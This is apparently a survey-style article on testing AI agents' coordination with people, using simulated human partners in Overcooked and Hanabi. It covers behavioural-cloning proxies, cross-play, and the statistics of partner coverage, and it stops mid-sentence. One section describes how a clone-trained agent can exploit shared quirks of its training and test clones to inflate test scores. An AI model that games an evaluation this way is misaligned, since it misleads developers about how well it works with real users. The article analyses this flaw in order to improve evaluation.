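# Testing Human-AI Coordination with Simulated Human Partners in Collaborative Games

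## Coordination with unfamiliar partners, and the games used to test it

Human-AI coordination is the problem of building artificial agents that can share a task with people. Researchers usually study it in cooperative games, where all players receive the same score. A recurring problem is that an agent that plays very well with a copy of itself can play badly with a person, and researchers want to find this weakness before release. Because sessions with people are slow and expensive, much of the testing uses a *simulated partner*, a program that takes the human's place. The *agent under test* is the AI agent whose ability to coordinate with people the researchers want to measure. Most of the evidence comes from Overcooked, a cooking game, and Hanabi, a card game.

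### Why a partner's mistake costs more in a cooperative game

Programs that practised only against themselves have reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and poker. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two small game trees to explain why this success does not necessarily extend to cooperation. In both, the agent chooses left or right, then the person chooses left or right, and the two choices determine the payoff.

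In the competitive tree, the person tries to minimize the agent's payoff. If the agent goes right, the person's best reply is left, which gives the agent 3. Going left would give the agent less than 3 against good play, so it goes right and expects 3. If the person mistakenly replies right, the agent gets 7 instead, and no mistake by the person can reduce the agent's payoff below 3.

In the cooperative tree, both players receive the same payoff. The best outcome, worth 8, is on the left branch, so an agent that assumes its partner is competent goes left. If that assumption is wrong and the person makes the wrong reply, both players get 1, the lowest payoff in the tree.

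The agent did not know how often real people err, and an agent cannot work that out from the rules of the game. The right move depends on it. If the person errs with probability *p*, the left branch is worth 8(1 − *p*) + 1·*p*, or 8 − 7*p*, on average. If the right branch gave 5 points whatever the person did, a figure invented for illustration, left would be the better choice only while *p* stayed below 3/7.

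*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) notes that in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, any equilibrium strategy (one of a pair in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone) guarantees a minimum payoff against every opponent. Cooperative games offer no such guarantee, and the value of a strategy depends on what the teammate does.

### Policies, returns and conventions

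A *policy* is a player's rule for acting. It gives the probability of each action, π(*a* | τ), where τ is the history of what the player has seen and done so far. The *return* is the total reward that the players collect in a game. For an agent with policy π_A and a partner with policy π_B, the expected return is

$$J(\pi_A,\pi_B)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where *r_t* is the shared reward at step *t*, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

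*Self-play* means training or scoring an agent with copies of itself, so its score is J(π, π). *Cross-play* means scoring it with a partner it did not train with. The easiest version pairs agents from separate runs of one training method that differ only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. A *best response* to a partner is the policy that earns the highest return with that partner. Developers can also seek a best response to a *partner population*, a set of partners, by maximising the average return across it.

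High self-play scores often depend on *conventions*, shared habits that give an action a meaning or role both partners must know. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and earn 1 point if they choose the same one. A program that trains with itself soon settles on one lever and scores 1 every time. A second program, trained separately, may settle on a different lever, in which case the two score 0 together. Strangers who cannot tell the levers apart can do no better than choose at random, for an expected score of 0.1.

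A more instructive version of the game makes one lever worth 0.9 points instead of 1. Two strangers who each pick at random among the other nine levers match one time in nine, so they score about 0.11 on average. If both pull the 0.9 lever, they are sure to score 0.9. Self-play never selects that lever, even though it is the better choice with a stranger, because a program can agree with its own copy on a lever worth 1.

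*Zero-shot coordination* is cooperation with a partner one has never practiced with. Hu and colleagues limited the term to partners whose designers had also prepared them to meet strangers, but many researchers now apply it to human partners too. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues observed in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) that people reasoning independently often arrive at compatible policies, while separate self-play runs often do not.

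One further technique matters because it supplies many of the simulated partners. *Behavioural cloning* treats imitation as a prediction problem. The developer takes records of human play, shows a model each recorded situation *s_t*, and trains it to predict the action *a_t* that the person took. A partner trained on human records in this or a related way is a *human proxy*. The standard training target is the *cross-entropy loss*,

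$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t),$$

where θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters and *N* for the number of recorded actions. Lower is better. If the model gave the person's actual move a probability of 0.5, that move adds 0.69 to the sum (with natural logarithms); a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30. Guessing evenly among six actions costs 1.79 every time. The loss covers only situations that people reached in the records, so a low value does not show how a clone will play once its own moves lead somewhere else.

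### Overcooked

Carroll and colleagues built Overcooked-AI, a simplified version of the commercial video game *Overcooked*, and it became a standard benchmark. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 700 papers use Overcooked to study zero-shot coordination.

Two players each control a chef in a small grid kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps while the soup cooks, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each delivery earns both players 20 points. At every step, a player chooses one of six actions: up, down, left, right, stay put, or "interact", whose effect depends on the tile in front of the chef. Onions and dishes never run out, so the only limit is time. Carroll and colleagues measured scores over games of 400 steps.

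Both players see the entire kitchen. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), which still uses the original five kitchens, gives as a reason for choosing the game that, with nothing hidden, trouble in coordinating must come from the partner's behaviour. The five layouts make different demands. The scores below come from *OvercookedV2* (2025), in which Gessler, Ellis and colleagues trained ten self-play agents per layout and then paired them with each other.

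| Layout | What the pair has to do | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Move around a tight shared space without colliding | 259 | 257 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Take the jobs that suit each chef's side of the kitchen | 278 | 278 |
| Coordination Ring | Travel between opposite corners without blocking each other | 214 | 96 |
| Forced Coordination | Work out a joint plan, since neither chef can serve a dish alone | 199 | 138 |
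| Counter Circuit | Pass onions across the counter instead of carrying them around it | 163 | 59 |

Unfamiliar partners of this kind coordinate almost perfectly in two of the kitchens, but people are harder to coordinate with even there. In Asymmetric Advantages, Carroll and colleagues saw self-play agents use only the top pot and wait for a delivery from it while the person filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, the agents usually stuck to one direction and kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

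Gessler and colleagues suggest that cross-play scores may be low because agents have never practised from the positions into which a stranger's timing or route puts them, rather than because their conventions clash. They collected positions from games between different agents and used them as starting points for further self-play, without training different agents together. Cross-play scores rose from 59 to 140 in Counter Circuit, from 138 to 193 in Forced Coordination and from 96 to 198 in Coordination Ring. They concluded that the original game is unsuitable as a benchmark for zero-shot coordination. That seems right for testing conventions, although a gap of 71 points between self-play and cross-play remained in Coordination Ring. The cause of low scores matters less in a test before release, because people also put agents in unfamiliar positions, and an agent that freezes there fails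 its user.

OvercookedV2, the replacement that Gessler and colleagues designed, limits how far each chef can see, hides some information and adds randomness. Some of its layouts require partners to settle on a convention during the game. In one of these, ordinary self-play agents average 194 with themselves and −30 with separately trained partners. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) nearly closed that gap, at least between programs, in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*. They had large language models write policies as computer code and revise them after trial games in self-play. On the same layout, policies written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 231 with themselves and 218 with policies from independent runs. The result shows that programs written by the same model can coordinate with each other, though Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that shared knowledge from the model's original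 training may help.

### Hanabi

In Hanabi, two to five players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees everyone's hand except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours; each colour contains three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and one 5. The players work together to try to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each card on a stack is worth one point, for a maximum of 25.

A player on turn does one of three things:

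- Give a hint. The player names a colour or a rank and points out every matching card in one teammate's hand. This costs one of eight shared information tokens.
- Discard a card, which recovers a token.
- Play a card without being certain what it is. If it does not fit on a stack, the team loses one of its three lives.

The third failed play ends the game, and under the published rules the team scores zero. Bard and colleagues point out that in much of the earlier research the team kept its points, so averages from different papers are not always comparable.

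Hints are too scarce to identify every card, so players also infer each other's intentions. Bard and colleagues count at most 29 hints in a game, in which the team needs to play 25 cards, each with a colour and a rank to establish. In a move called the finesse, Anna tells Carl that he holds a 2. Carl assumes it is the white 2, which is playable, and prepares to play it. Ben, who plays before Carl, can see that it is the red 2, which is not playable yet. He reasons that Anna would not set Carl up to fail, so his own newest card must be the red 1. Playing it makes the red 2 playable, so one hint places two cards, but the move fails if Ben does not reason this way.

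Hanabi therefore tests whether partners attach the same meaning to a signal, while Overcooked mostly tests movement, timing and the division of labour. Agents trained by self-play invent their own meanings. Hu and colleagues found one agent that hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", while its separately trained partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Agents of this type averaged 23.97 points when paired with themselves and 2.52 when paired with each other. Later training methods are designed to prevent such private codes. One of them, off-belief learning, starts from the literal content of hints.

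More recent results from Chirra and colleagues show how much a training method's score can depend on the partner. Their standard self-play agents for two-player Hanabi scored 24.53 with themselves, 15.63 with agents from other runs of the same method, 13.60 with bots trained on records of human games, and 3.96 with a bot that follows the written conventions of a community of human players. Both kinds of bot play well with their own copies, scoring 23.80 and 21.05 respectively.

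Hu and colleagues also tested two agents with 20 members of a board game club. One, a self-play agent, scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents trained from other random seeds, but averaged only 9.15 with these people, even though teams kept their points after a third mistake. The players were not experts, which must explain some of the drop, but not all of it, because the same people averaged 15.75 with an agent whose training had discouraged arbitrary conventions. The result is preliminary, as Hu and colleagues say, because each person played only one game with each agent, but it is a clear warning that an agent's scores with other programs can overstate how well it plays with people.

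### Testing before release

Testing a coordination agent before release means pairing the trained agent with partners it did not meet in training and recording how well the team does. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) warn that rigid conventions can endanger people who are unable to adapt to them, in applications such as shared control of vehicles.

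Real people would be the obvious partners, but *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) lists several obstacles. Researchers must obtain ethics approval, recruit participants, coordinate them and measure what they do, all of which takes far longer than running a program on a fixed benchmark. Zhang and colleagues, for example, paid 73 participants an average of $19.46 an hour to play 200-step games with six agents, and covered two of the five Overcooked layouts. The expense is modest, but a developer who changes the agent the next day has to recruit again, and a training run may produce dozens of versions worth checking.

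Human results are also hard to repeat. Bard and colleagues mention fatigue, and they noticed that people in online Hanabi rooms often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach, which biases any record of finished games. Players at the same table can also read a partner's eye movements or hesitation. Carroll and colleagues saw participants learn an agent's habits during a game and move out of its way, so the same person cannot serve as a fresh partner twice. A second laboratory will never have exactly the same group of people.

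A simulated partner removes these obstacles by supplying the actions that a person would have taken. It does not tire, and it can start in the same state for every agent tested. Dizdarević and colleagues score each agent over 1,000 games with their human proxies, far more than a small group of volunteers could play. Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes (2026), in *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides*, add that simulated people would let developers try situations that are impractical or unsafe to stage with real ones. Outside games, *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) describes a similar choice between human studies that do not scale and benchmarks that leave the human out, and proposes simulated users as one way forward.

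Kulveit and colleagues propose three tiers of testing. Developers would first run the system alone, which is fast and cheap, then use simulated partners to improve how it collaborates, and keep real participants for systems close to deployment. They reject simulation as a substitute for the last tier because current simulated people built on language models probably show too little of the bias, fatigue, emotion and variety of real users. Chirra and colleagues likewise do not accept their own high scores as evidence of safe or effective coordination with people in the real world. Tests with people can also measure things that a score leaves out. Zhang and colleagues had participants rate how well each agent adapted, how much it got in their way and how frustrating it was, which a program that only supplies the other chef's moves cannot do.

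## Testing with a single partner cloned from human play

The usual way to test an Overcooked agent without people is to pair it with a program trained to imitate recorded human play and measure the team's score. This method dates from the 2019 paper in which Carroll and colleagues introduced the benchmark. *ZSC-Eval* (2023), a toolkit for testing coordination agents, calls their imitation programs, or human proxies, the most widely used evaluation partners.

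### From recorded games to a test partner

Carroll and colleagues recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and had them play in pairs on a web page. Each game was meant to last about 1,200 steps, three times as long as the games later used for scoring. The researchers threw out games that ended early and games in which the pair earned less than roughly what one person could have earned alone.

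| Layout | Minimum score to keep a game | Games kept | How well the clones played with their own copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 220 | 16 | Mostly like an average person |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 280 | 17 | Mostly like an average person |
| Coordination Ring | 150 | 16 | Mostly like an average person |
| Forced Coordination | 160 | 12 | Much worse |
| Counter Circuit | 180 | 15 | Much worse |

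They then divided each layout's games at random into two groups and separated every game into two records, one per chef. That gave about 36,000 recorded decisions per layout, half in each group. From one group they built a *training clone*, which they could use freely when developing agents. From the other they built a *test clone*, called H_Proxy in the paper, which stood in for the unknown human. Holding back data for testing is standard in machine learning, but here they used that data to build a partner.

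Both clones are small neural networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, trained by behavioural cloning on 85% of their group's data and checked on the rest. Their input is a hand-designed list of 64 numbers, which includes the chef's own position and direction, the relative positions of the other chef, the serving area and the nearest onion, dish, soup and dispensers, and the location of the nearest pot in each condition, from empty to ready. The agents trained by reinforcement learning instead received the complete kitchen as a stack of 20 grids. Hand-designed features help when data are scarce because "the nearest onion is two tiles to the left" means the same thing anywhere in the kitchen, and the network does not have to learn that from a handful of games.

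The clones still tended to get stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into the other chef. Carroll and colleagues added a rule that makes a clone take a random action after three steps in the same position. As far as they could tell, the rule changed nothing else about the clone's play.

Finally, they trained five versions of each clone, differing only in random seed, and picked by hand one training clone and one test clone per layout so that the test clone scored slightly higher. They reasoned that a clone usually plays a little worse than the people it copies, so an agent trained with a clone would probably have a somewhat better partner in real use.

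### Scores with the test clone

Carroll and colleagues compared four kinds of learned agent:

- The self-play agent practised only with its own copy.
- The population-based agent came from a group of three that practised with one another. After each round, a copy of the best agent with slightly altered training settings replaced the worst.
- The imitation agent was simply the training clone, put in the agent's seat.
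- The clone-trained agent used reinforcement learning to find a best response to the training clone.

On every layout except Forced Coordination, where neither chef can score alone, an agent that practised with a competent clone from the start let the clone earn the points and never learned to cook well. On those layouts, Carroll and colleagues therefore started the agent in self-play, paired with a copy of itself, and gradually replaced the copy with the clone.

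Each agent played 400-step games with the test clone. The researchers averaged the results over 100 games, or *rollouts*, for each of five separately trained versions of the agent, then repeated the comparison with the starting positions swapped. The self-play and population-based agents, which did very well with partners like themselves, struggled even to match the imitation agent, and the clone-trained agent did better than both of them.

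A poor score with a clone could mean that the clone plays badly. To check this, Carroll and colleagues trained another agent with the test clone itself and called its score the "gold standard", an estimate of the most that any agent could earn with that partner. The gold standard was lower than what two self-play agents earn together, so the clone's mistakes did reduce the score. But self-play agents paired with the test clone scored well below the gold standard, a gap that the clone's weakness cannot explain. The agent trained with a separate clone came closer, and Carroll and colleagues attributed its remaining gap to differences between that clone and the test clone.

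A separate experiment with planning programs shows how much those differences can matter. A planner searches ahead for the best sequence of actions instead of learning a policy, which was computationally feasible on only two layouts. One planner assumed that its partner would follow the best joint plan. It outscored the self-play agents when paired with its own copy, but did far worse than the gold standard with the test clone, apparently because it planned for a partner that moved efficiently and the clone, like the people it copied, was much slower. Performance recovered when the researchers gave a planner the test clone's exact policy.

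They also gave a planner the training clone's policy and then paired it with the test clone. The planner often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and earned little or nothing. To keep the search manageable, the researchers had made every player always choose its most probable action. Without randomness, a wrong prediction that returns the game to an earlier position will keep doing so. (The games lasted only 100 steps, and the researchers multiplied the scores by four.) The two clones had the same design and learned from games in the same pool, yet a planner that relied on one to predict the other often failed. A real person presumably differs from either clone much more than the clones differ from each other.

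### The same comparison with 60 people

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people, again through Mechanical Turk. Each person played all five layouts with one of three agents: self-play, population-based or clone-trained. The clone-trained agent scored higher than both others in three layouts and roughly tied with the better of them in the remaining two. In some cases it and its human partner also outscored pairs of people.

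An analysis of variance, which tests whether groups differ by more than the variation within them would explain, found an effect of agent type, F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01. In pairwise comparisons, the clone-trained agent outperformed the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-based agent (p < .01). The simulated test had therefore ranked the best agent first but overstated its advantage. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits, which a clone cannot do. They attribute the clone-trained agent's weaker results in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit to poor clones, since training with an inaccurate model of people gives an agent wrong expectations.

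To check this explanation, the researchers measured how well each program predicted the moves that people made in these games. Both clones had a much lower cross-entropy loss than the self-play and population-based agents. If anything, the comparison understates the gap, because the researchers treated any probability below 0.001 as 0.001, which limits the loss for a single move to 6.9. They did this because the self-play and population-based agents often gave very low probabilities to the moves people made.

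The statistical result depends partly on which games are included. After inspecting the records, Carroll and colleagues removed broken games, such as those in which the person did nothing, and uncooperative games, in which the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to see what would make it fail. They report removing 41 games out of at most 300. With the uncooperative games included, the effect of agent type was F(2,250) = 4.10. The paper reports this as p < .01, but the figures give a p-value of about .02. The clone-trained agent still beat the population-based one, but its advantage over self-play narrowly missed significance (p = .06).

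Removing those games is reasonable if the goal is to measure how well an agent helps someone who wants to cook. It is harder to justify in a pre-release test, because customers will also try to see what makes a product fail.

The size of the drop in scores from simulated partners to people is also uncertain because the two sets of scores come from slightly different agents. After the user study, Carroll and colleagues improved the agents' training settings and updated the simulated results, but did not repeat the study with people.

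### What a single clone leaves out

The test clone was trained on very little human play: half of the 12 to 17 games available for each layout, or six to nine games. Zhang and colleagues still used the same records for their human proxies in 2026.

*Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024), which presents an agent called Albatross, reports that 58% of the actions in the human records are "do nothing" and suggests that the game ran too fast for people to respond at every step. If that share held on each layout, a clone would have learned from only about 6,400 decisions to move or interact.

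It also makes the cross-entropy loss easy to misread. A model that gives "stay" a probability of 0.58 regardless of what is happening in the kitchen, and divides the rest evenly among the other five actions, would have a loss of about 1.36, well below the 1.79 for guessing uniformly.

Clones trained on such data tend to stand still, which Carroll and colleagues addressed with the random move. The paper on PECAN, an earlier agent, kept that rule and also removed "stay" from the clone's options, and the Albatross paper copied this setup. Albatross's average lead of 37.6% over PECAN was therefore measured with a partner that can never choose to wait, although waiting was the most common action in the data. The modified clone may well play better than the original, but it is a different partner, so scores earned with the two are not directly comparable. The game's rules have also changed between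 software versions. A newer version lets players start cooking with ingredients missing, which wastes the soup and makes the task much harder to learn.

Removing weak games narrows the test further. In Cramped Room, the clone learned only from pairs who scored at least 220, which means 11 soups. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) followed a similar procedure for four new layouts, keeping 28 to 31 games for each after removing those that suggested a player was not engaged. Such filters remove disengaged players, but they may also remove beginners who were trying. Beginners are common in these studies. Nearly half of the 80 participants whom Liang, Chen and colleagues recruited for *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) described themselves as novices at Overcooked.

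Carroll and colleagues chose the test clone by hand, and their error bars don't capture the effect of that choice. The error bars reflect the variation among five versions of each agent, all tested with the same clone. Each layout had four other test clones trained on the same games, and the published scores don't show whether the agents would have ranked in the same order with those. Rerunning the test with all five clones would take little compute and would at least show how much the results depend on the choice.

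More data would solve some of these problems, but a single clone would still learn one set of probabilities for everybody. Suppose that half the players in Coordination Ring always walk clockwise and the other half always walk anticlockwise. A clone that fits both groups will go either way with equal probability at the starting point, so it can be accurate about the average player without resembling any individual player. Its input also describes only the present situation, so it has no record of an earlier choice to stick to, except what the chef's position and direction show.

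*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) looked for this narrowness by plotting the clones' games alongside recorded human games for Asymmetric Advantages, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. It found that the clones did not cover everything people did, and concluded that scores with these clones cannot comprehensively compare training methods.

### How a clone-trained agent can exploit the test

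The test has another weakness when the agent was trained with a clone. Training maximises J(π_A, π_train), the agent's return with the training clone. The test measures J(π_A, π_test), its return with the test clone, but the developer wants to know J(π_A, π_human), its return with people. A quirk that both clones share but people lack can raise the test score without raising the score with people.

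The clones could easily share quirks because they have the same network design and hand-made features, learned from players recruited and filtered in the same way, and follow the same rule for getting unstuck. In a hypothetical example, an agent needs to get through a narrow passage where the clone is standing. If the agent keeps pushing forward, the clone will soon make a random move and may clear the way. The agent could learn from this that pushing works. Pushing would also work with the test clone, but a person might push back or stop cooperating.

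Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, explain why reinforcement learning encourages this kind of behaviour. The agent earns reward for any situation in which the clone's biases happen to help, so its training drifts towards situations that rarely occur when two people play together. The clone was trained on few or no examples of these, and may not behave as a person would. Holding back half of the games stops the agent from benefiting from the particular records used for the test, but the test clone can be just as unreliable in unfamiliar situations, and in similar ways. Carroll and colleagues thought that the training clone was probably closer to the test clone than to a real person, and gave this as a reason for the user study.

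In their main comparison, Liang and colleagues used the proxy to score only the agents trained with simulated populations. They evaluated clone-trained agents with people instead, writing that such agents "can easily exploit this metric".

An experiment in their appendix supports the decision. In Counter Circuit, they compared a clone-trained agent with their own best agent, which had trained with many different generated partners. When tested with a held-out human proxy, their agent learned faster but did not finish with a better score. With people, it averaged 91.1 points, while the clone-trained agent averaged 53.5. Even an agent trained without any human data averaged 76.2. Counter Circuit is also one of the two layouts where Carroll and colleagues had found the clones to be poor models of people. If the training clone and the test clone are wrong in the same way, the error will not show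 up in the score.

Clone-trained agents can still be good partners for people. In a harder kitchen that Liang and colleagues designed, with tomatoes as well as onions, the clone-trained agent averaged 85.3 with people, against 93.1 for their best agent, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = .43). But an agent with a high proxy score may play either well or badly with people. Developers who train an agent on human data therefore can't rely on the proxy score to find out whether the data helped, and need to test the agent with people or with a partner built in some other way.

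### Continued use in 2026

Researchers still use the cloned partner, often alongside a study with people. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) train an agent with partners that lose points for entering certain states and so have to find other ways to do the job. They took the records of human play and the cloning model from Carroll and colleagues' published code. They also had 40 people play with seven kinds of agent on all five layouts. Their method came first on every layout, with the clone and with people.

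Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, propose an agent that switches between several learned skills, with an extra reward for making the skills distinct. They tested it with one fixed partner cloned from the same human data, and noted that such clones can favour a single action or stall. Neither team trained its own agent with the clone, so Liang and colleagues' objection does not apply to these results, but a single clone still covers only a narrow range of partner behaviour.

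Ahmad and colleagues also tested their agent and an older rival with 24 people. Their agent beat the rival on all five layouts, as it had with the clone. Replacing the clone with people lowered the new agent's score from 149 to 118 in Cramped Room but raised it from 124 to 198 in Asymmetric Advantages, and the rival's scores changed in the same directions. Because the clone was a better partner than these participants in one layout and a worse one in the other, no single correction to the scores with the clone would predict the scores with people.

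## Why a range of partners exposes failures that one partner hides

A score with one partner measures how well an agent copes with one way of playing. People play in different ways, so a test also has to measure how the score changes from person to person. Liang and colleagues describe these differences with a *style variable*, *z*, a hidden quantity that represents traits such as a player's strategy, skill and reaction speed. Each value of *z* gives a different partner policy π_z, and they model the human population as a probability distribution *D* over *z*.

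### The error from testing with one partner

Let V_z(π_A) be the agent's expected return with a partner of style *z*. Its average return with people is

$$\bar V(\pi_A)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[V_z(\pi_A)\big].$$

Liang and colleagues train agents to maximise this average, and a tester wants to estimate it. A test with a single proxy replaces *D* with one point, so it measures V_z only at that point.

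Suppose that every return lies between 0 and *M*, and that the test uses a simulated population *D′* in place of *D*. The error in the average then has a limit:

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}[V_z]-\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D'}[V_z]\big|\le M\cdot \mathrm{TV}(D,D').$$

TV is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that *D* and *D′* give to the same set of styles. It is 0 when the two distributions match and 1 when they have no styles in common. The limit holds because turning *D* into *D′* means moving a fraction TV of the probability from some styles to others, and the returns for any two styles differ by at most *M*.

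If a proxy has the same style as 70% of people, the distance is 0.3 and the average could be wrong by up to 0.3*M*. If *z* varies continuously, as reaction speed does, almost nobody matches the proxy exactly. The distance is then 1 and the error bound is *M*, which adds nothing because returns already lie between 0 and *M*. Two people whose reactions differ by a few milliseconds will probably score about the same with an agent, so a tester can group similar styles before doing the calculation, although a group that is too broad can hide a failure.

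### An invented example with two directions

Suppose that 70% of people always circle a kitchen clockwise and the other 30% always go anticlockwise. Agent A is fast but expects everyone to go clockwise. Agent B is slower and gives way to people going in either direction. All the numbers here are invented.

| | With clockwise players (70%) | With anticlockwise players (30%) | Average over people | Worst case |
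|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 200 | 20 | 146 | 20 |
| Agent B | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |

With a clockwise proxy as the partner, A scores 200 and B scores 150. With a population that has the right mix of partners, A averages 146 and B averages 150, and the results also show that A is almost useless to three people in ten. The proxy overstates A's average by 54 points, close to the limit of 0.3 × 200 = 60.

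A would have the higher average if more than about 72% of people went clockwise. A survey of 25 people could not settle whether they do, since its standard error would be about nine percentage points. A's score of 20 with anticlockwise players does not depend on the survey. This is a good reason to record scores separately for each style, which also lets a tester recalculate the average when better estimates of the mix of styles become available.

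Real players are less consistent than the ones in the invented example. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) studied 25 people playing Coordination Ring with an agent that had learned eight computer-generated conventions. A classifier estimated which convention each situation in their games fitted, and it matched 2,349 of 5,000 situations to one convention with a probability above 50%. The first convention was the one followed most often by 20 people, the eighth by three and the third by two, but nobody followed one convention throughout. A proxy for the most common convention would therefore have roughly represented only 20 of the 25 people. The classifier also could not recognise any human convention outside its eight. Carroll and colleagues had the impression that people in this kitchen did not insist on either direction, so the rigid players in the invented example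 exaggerate the problem.

### Why a clone of everybody can resemble nobody

Training one clone on records from both groups does not necessarily help. If nothing in its input shows which way it was going, the clone will choose clockwise with probability 0.7 at every decision. Over five decisions, the chance that it keeps to one direction is

$$0.7^5+0.3^5\approx 0.17.$$

Every person in the example keeps to one direction, while the clone changes direction at least once in 83% of runs. An agent that works well with both groups of people might still do badly with the clone.

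The cross-entropy loss would do little to reveal this problem. This clone's loss is 0.61 per decision, the lowest possible for a model that uses only the current situation. A model that also used its first choice to predict the other four would have a loss of 0.61 on the first and zero on the rest, for an average of 0.12.

Sometimes the present situation contains enough information to prevent the problem. The input to Carroll and colleagues' clones includes the direction the chef is facing, so a clone halfway along a corridor will probably keep going. But a chef has to turn towards a pot or dispenser to use it, and its direction then no longer shows which way it came, so the clone needs some memory to stay consistent there.

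In *Behavior Transformers*, Shafiullah, Cui and colleagues (2022) tested several kinds of clone on robot and driving tasks with more than one good solution. In one task, a robot had to push two blocks into two squares, and the demonstrations began with either block equally often. A standard clone reached a first block in 67% of trials but never reached the second. Their own model, which takes recent history as input and chooses between separate clusters of actions, put both blocks into squares in 71% of trials. Some of the other methods kept switching between solutions.

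Removing history reduced the success of Shafiullah and colleagues' model by 35% in the driving task but by only 5% in the block task, perhaps because the positions of the blocks already show which one the robot has started on. The driving task also showed that a clone can misrepresent a mixed group by leaving out a behavior or getting its frequency wrong. Half the demonstrations turned left and half turned right, but the standard clone never turned left. Their model did both, though in the wrong proportions, with 34% left and 64% right.

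With continuous actions such as steering angles, a clone can also average two good actions into a bad one. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, explain that the average typically matches nothing that any demonstrator did. An Overcooked clone chooses among six separate actions, so it does not blend left and right, but it can still be inconsistent from one step to the next. Predicting a short run of actions at once makes a clone more consistent, and a learned code for the player's style can too. Mixed data is a problem only where people solve the task differently. Datres and colleagues found few situations with several valid actions in the standard robot simulation benchmarks, and ordinary cloning remained competitive there.

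### How many partners a test needs

If a tester draws *n* partners at random from the human population, the chance that none of them has a style held by a share *q* of people is (1 − *q*)^*n*. For a style held by 2% of people, 50 partners will all lack it with probability 0.98^50, or 0.36. To have a 95% chance of including it, the tester needs

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.98}\approx 148.3,$$

which means 149 partners.

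| Share of people with the style | Chance that 50 partners all lack it | Partners needed for a 95% chance of including it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.005 | 29 |
| 5% | 0.08 | 59 |
| 2% | 0.36 | 149 |
| 1% | 0.61 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 0.95 | 2,995 |

The same arithmetic applies to studies with people. A group of 80, the size of Liang and colleagues' study, has a 20% chance of including nobody with the style that 2% of players have. The three agents in Carroll and colleagues' study met an average of 20 people each, and a group of 20 has a 67% chance of including nobody with that style. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* similarly argues that a user study of any reasonable size will probably miss unusual cases that eventually occur after release if the user base is large enough.

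Playing more games with the same partner does not expose the failures that other partners would. A thousand games with one clone give a precise score for that partner only. Twenty clones are also not equivalent to 20 random people if they all learned from the same records and differ only in their random seeds, as the clones in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* did. The researchers considered training a separate clone for each player, but could not get enough gameplay data from each person. Their test used 10 clones and 10 planning programs whose habits they set by hand.

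Setting a simulated partner's habits by hand is the easiest way to include a rare style that the tester already knows about. Random sampling is more useful for styles that nobody has thought of, but if the simulator cannot produce a style, the tester will miss it however many partners they draw.

Liang and colleagues used the method from *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* to generate partners for a game kitchen with onions and tomatoes, and none of the partners used tomatoes. An onion cook and a tomato cook can ruin a game beyond recovery when they play together, and the method tends not to include both. A generative model trained on these partners never used tomatoes either, and agents trained with either set of partners did poorly with people. Liang and colleagues used these partners for training, but a test population made the same way would have the same gap, so an agent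 that cannot work with a tomato cook could pass the test.

### Coverage and fidelity

*Coverage* is the share of real human styles that a partner population contains. *Fidelity* is how closely each simulated partner matches the people it stands for. A test can go wrong on either count. If V̂_z is the agent's return with the simulated version of style *z*, the total error in the average is at most

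$$M\cdot\mathrm{TV}(D,D')+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D'}\big|V_z-\hat V_z\big|.$$

The first term comes from the wrong mix of styles, and the second from partners that play their style incorrectly. Including every style in the test does not make the first term zero. In the two-direction example, a test with equal numbers of clockwise and anticlockwise partners includes both styles but gives agent A an average of 110 instead of 146.

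Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) show in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* how a population of simulated partners can become more human-like and still lack variety. They used a game in which two players land a spacecraft together, one controlling the main engine and the other the side thrusters. They gave 45 simulated partners human-like reaction delays and limits on perception, which varied between partners. They then used 22 measures of play to compare solo landings by these partners, by 45 programs without such limits and by 20 people.

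Their overall measure was the energy distance,

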